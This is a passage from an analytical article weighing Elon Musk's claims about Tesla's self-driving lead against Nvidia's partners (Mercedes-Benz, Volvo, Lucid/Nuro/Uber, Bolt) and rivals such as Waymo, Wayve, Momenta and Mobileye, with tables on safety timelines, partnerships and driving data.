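| Failures that would become major collisions | Time to match the US highway average | Time to become ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 years | 2.0 years |

Musk's estimate of "several years" is plausible on most of these assumptions, especially if "much safer" means about ten times as safe. The assumption of a steady pace is probably too optimistic, since engineers fix the common failures first and the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. But human drivers crash more often per mile in cities than on highways, so self-driving cars have a lower standard to beat in cities.

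Tesla's own history also supports Musk's argument. The company had a test version of FSD in about 11,700 customers' cars in October 2021, and it began testing cars with no one on board in Austin about four years later. It still has too few driverless miles to show how safe those cars are. Electrek pointed out that Musk often forgets the long tail when he forecasts Tesla's progress. He can't easily argue that the long tail will delay Nvidia's customers for many years and also be 99% confident that unsupervised FSD will work everywhere in 2027.

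The premise is weaker when applied to Nvidia's customers, because some of them don't have to start from scratch. Nuro began testing Lucid Gravity robotaxis for Uber in December 2025 with a human operator in the driver's seat (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*). Nuro received a California permit for driverless testing in May 2026, and on 24 November, less than a year after testing began, the companies announced tests with no safety driver.

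Nuro had already spent years developing its software on other vehicles, so it took longer than 11 months to go from "sort of works" to driverless. But a carmaker can benefit from a supplier's earlier work, as Lucid did, and Musk's forecast largely leaves this out.

The Lucid tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, a small part of the San Francisco Bay Area, and they don't show that the cars are much safer than human drivers. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will take the first rides and that the companies expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

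Musk's first premise also matters little for supervised driving, because the driver has to handle the long tail in a Tesla as well as in a rival's car. A carmaker can therefore compete with FSD as soon as it sells a Level 2 system that people like using. Hogan thought the Mercedes-Benz system drove about as confidently as the FSD version he had tried in late 2025. If Mercedes-Benz keeps to its plan for a national launch in spring 2027, American buyers will be able to compare the two themselves a little over a year after Musk's post.

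### Are carmakers fitting the cameras and computers?

Musk's second premise was that established carmakers would be slow to install the hardware. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Calls Out Automakers For Doing ‘Very Little’*, he complained that they were doing "very little" and said they would have to add high-bandwidth communication within the car, among other things.

Some carmakers had already started fitting the hardware. Every CLA has the sensors for whole-route driving, whether or not the buyer pays for the software. Volvo's large electric SUV, the EX90, already has Nvidia's Orin and Xavier computers, according to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026). These carmakers did not wait for self-driving software to become much safer than a human, so Musk was wrong to treat the two periods as entirely separate.

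But the Level 4 cars that Nvidia's partners are planning need more hardware than a Level 2 car like the CLA. If a camera or computer fails in a CLA, the driver can take over, whereas a driverless car needs backup equipment to stay under control. In January, Soares said the planned Level 4 S-Class would have backup computing and a combination of cameras, radar and lidar. The CLA has no lidar, so Mercedes-Benz can't turn the ones it has already sold into that kind of robotaxi with a software update.

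The partners' announcements range from a finished car to an expression of interest. Many refer to Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design for the car's computer and sensors. In October 2026 Nvidia and its partners began using the name "Alpamayo Stack" for driving software that carmakers install. The stack appears to be either DRIVE AV under a new name or its successor, and is separate from the research models that anyone can download.

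| Company | What it has done with Nvidia | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz (CLA) | Uses Nvidia's computer and, outside China, DRIVE AV | Car on sale; whole-route software not on general sale in the United States or Europe |
| Volvo (EX90) | Uses Nvidia's computers | Car on sale |
| Lucid, Nuro and Uber | Test Lucid Gravity robotaxis with Nuro's software; Nuro is an Nvidia customer | Driving without supervision in tests since November 2026 |
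| Uber | Agreed in March 2026 to launch a fleet with DRIVE AV | Agreement; first two areas planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Mercedes-Benz (S-Class) | Announced Level 4 rides through Uber in January 2026; extended its partnership in October | Agreement; no launch date |
| Volvo (future car) | Chose Hyperion and Alpamayo Stack in October 2026 | Agreement; no model name or launch date |
| Bolt | Chose Alpamayo Stack for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in October 2026 | Plan; data collection to start in 2027 |
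| BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan | Joined Nvidia's Hyperion programme in March 2026 | In development |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | Showed a self-driving van on Hyperion in October 2026 | Demonstration |
| VinFast | Is working with the software company Autobrains on Level 4 cars for South-East Asia | Early development |
| JLR | Showed interest in Alpamayo in January 2026; belonged to Nvidia's Halos Safe group by October | Interest |

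The announcement with Uber is the best test of Nvidia's own driverless software because it names places and dates. Nvidia wrote in March that the fleet would run entirely on DRIVE AV. The fleet is due to start in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities on four continents by 2028. Going from no cities to 28 in less than two years would be very fast, and Nvidia's whole-route software was not ready by the first-quarter date it gave for the CLA.

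Mercedes-Benz is further from a driverless service than its announcements may suggest. On 16 October it extended its partnership with Nvidia towards Level 4. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving" (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). But the companies gave no launch date or financial terms and did not report approval for a new driverless system (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*).

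The nearer step is supervised driving in Germany, where Mercedes-Benz expected approval for its city function soon, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026).

Volvo's plan is vaguer. On 15 October it announced a future car that would gradually introduce what it calls "eyes-off and mind-off" driving from door to door, including parking. The company has not named the model or given a date (Zurvas, 2026, *Volvo NVIDIA Deal Puts Eyes-Off Driving in the Next Volvo*).

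The largest number in the table is for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that wants at least 25,000 Level 4 Lucid vehicles in Europe, about 19 times the number of robotaxis Tesla had in early December. But Bolt plans to start collecting driving data in Madrid only in 2027, and it needs permission to do so. Potter wrote in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the projects at Nvidia's October conference in Berlin was yet a full commercial service.

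Smaller commitments deserve less weight. In a June release from Nvidia, the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast said it was "exploring" a practical and affordable route to Level 4. JLR takes part in Nvidia's work on safety testing as a member of the Halos Safe group, but membership does not commit it to selling a particular car.

The history of these partnerships supports Musk's view that carmakers are slow. Mercedes-Benz signed with Nvidia in 2020 and will need about seven years to offer whole-route driving across the United States. Volvo has worked with Nvidia since 2017 and still has no date for its door-to-door system. A second or third car should take less time, because engineers can reuse much of the first one's software and testing. Even so, a carmaker that chose Nvidia in late 2026 would have to move quickly to have large numbers of driverless-capable cars on sale before 2031.

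Robotaxis could arrive sooner because they don't need to be sold in large numbers to the public. A fleet of 2,500 would be a tenth of Bolt's plan and a tiny order for a carmaker, but almost twice the size of Tesla's fleet in early December 2026. Tesla is adding cars quickly, so the comparison will change, but it shows why Musk's argument about established carmakers is a poor guide to when Tesla will face competition for passengers.

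### Tesla's fleet against Nvidia's data and simulation

Musk's case for Tesla's lead also rests on data. Tesla can draw training examples from millions of customers' cars, while Nvidia relies more on its own recordings, data from partners and simulation.

Some comparisons make Nvidia's position look much worse than it is by using only the 1,727 hours of driving that Nvidia gives to outside developers. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of video, 67 times as much. To compare these amounts with Tesla's miles, the table assumes an average speed of 40 mph:

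| Driving | Hours | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's published dataset | 1,727 | 69,000 |
| Video used to train Alpamayo 2 Super | 115,000 | 4.6 million |
| Customers' driving with FSD on current-generation hardware in North America, 2025 | 47.5 million | 1.9 billion |

Tesla's customers drove about 400 times as far in one year as the cars in Alpamayo's training videos. Nvidia used its 115,000 hours of video to train a model, but the size of Tesla's training set is unknown because Tesla uploads only selected moments from its fleet and does not publish how much of that footage it uses. If Tesla kept 1% of the 47.5 million hours its customers drove that year, it would have 475,000 hours, about four times Nvidia's total. If it kept 0.1%, it would have less than half as much as Nvidia.

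Tesla's large fleet helps it more by finding unusual events than by gathering a lot of video. A situation that occurs once every 10 million miles would have come up about 190 times while Tesla's customers were using FSD in 2025. In 4.6 million miles of randomly chosen driving, the expected number is 0.46, and the chance of recording even one example is about 37% (1 − e^(−0.46)). Nvidia can improve those odds by recording where unusual things happen, but it can't look for a situation that nobody has thought of.

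Simulation is Nvidia's main answer to the data Tesla collects from its customers' driving. Nvidia wrote in January that developers could turn data from real-world driving into "billions of virtual" miles. If one car records a mattress falling from a lorry, a simulator can repeat the scene at dusk, in rain, at different speeds and with another car alongside. Tesla might wait years for its customers to meet all those combinations, and each encounter could put people in danger.

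Those virtual miles are less useful than the same number of real ones, however. Simulation is better for practising known problems than for discovering new ones. Ten thousand versions of the falling mattress teach the model very little about a loose horse on a slip road. Engineers have to record or imagine the horse before they can simulate it, and if they simulate it inaccurately, the model may learn to respond to movements that a real horse wouldn't make.

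Nvidia's other answer is reasoning, and at the launch of Alpamayo it argued that models able to reason about cause and effect can handle situations outside their training. If that works, a model that has never encountered a horse on a slip road might still work out that the horse could bolt and the car should slow down. The idea is sensible, but KAIST found that Alpamayo's path often doesn't follow its written reasons, so it would be unwise to assume that reasoning can replace the missing examples.

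Ride-hailing fleets might give Nvidia real driving data on a much larger scale. Uber and Nvidia are building what they call a data factory to pick out rare situations from fleet driving, according to NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*. If a robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year, 38,000 of them would match the 1.9 billion miles that Tesla's customers drove with FSD in 2025. Uber and Nvidia's goal of 100,000 vehicles would exceed that, but a first fleet of 1,000 would drive only 50 million miles a year and encounter a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles about five times.

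Tesla also records useful moments when people drive without FSD, so Nvidia's partners need more than 38,000 robotaxis to match Tesla's supply. For everyone to benefit, the partners would also have to let Nvidia use their recordings in software for other customers.

Waymo's progress is the best reason to doubt that the company with the largest fleet must win. Waymo was well ahead of Tesla in driverless mileage in 2026, even though Tesla's customers had driven about 40 times as far with supervised FSD. Waymo's cars have more types of sensor and operate in limited areas that the company can study closely. Tesla's data should be a greater advantage if the goal is a car that can drive almost anywhere, because it is harder to prepare in advance for all the unusual roads and situations such a car would meet.

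### The rivals missing from the two-company contest

Waymo led the commercial robotaxi business when Musk and Huang had their exchange, Bloomberg reported. Tesla could stay ahead of every carmaker that uses DRIVE AV and still lose passengers to Waymo. That would not necessarily hurt Nvidia, since Huang says Waymo is a customer.

Several other developers whose driving software competes with Nvidia's also buy its hardware or use its tools. Nvidia's *What Is A Robotaxi?* lists Wayve, Nuro, Pony.ai, WeRide and Momenta as well as Waymo. A carmaker can therefore catch up with Tesla by running another developer's software on an Nvidia computer, as Lucid may do with Nuro's.

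Wayve, a British company, sells driving software that it can adapt to different manufacturers' cars. Nissan has chosen it for the next generation of its driver-assistance system, ProPILOT. Uber and Nvidia are working with Wayve to bring robotaxis to Uber's network. A carmaker that can get a better system from Wayve has little reason to buy Nvidia's DRIVE AV, though Nvidia could still sell it the chip.

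Momenta is ahead of Nvidia with one important customer, Mercedes-Benz. Momenta's software already drives whole routes in the Chinese version of the CLA, while most Western buyers are waiting for Nvidia's DRIVE AV. Political restrictions may make it difficult for Momenta to repeat that success in the United States, but Tesla still has to compete with it in China.

Mobileye and Huawei threaten Nvidia more directly because each can sell a carmaker both the driving software and the chip. Volkswagen developed its self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, with Mobileye's system. In October 2026, Volkswagen showed a version on Nvidia's Hyperion, which 凤凰网 described as a way to support different self-driving systems. Volkswagen may want a second supplier without planning to drop Mobileye.

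In China, carmakers such as Seres use Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs on Huawei's own chips. Chinese buyers can therefore get a car with whole-route assistance without Tesla's software or Nvidia's computer.
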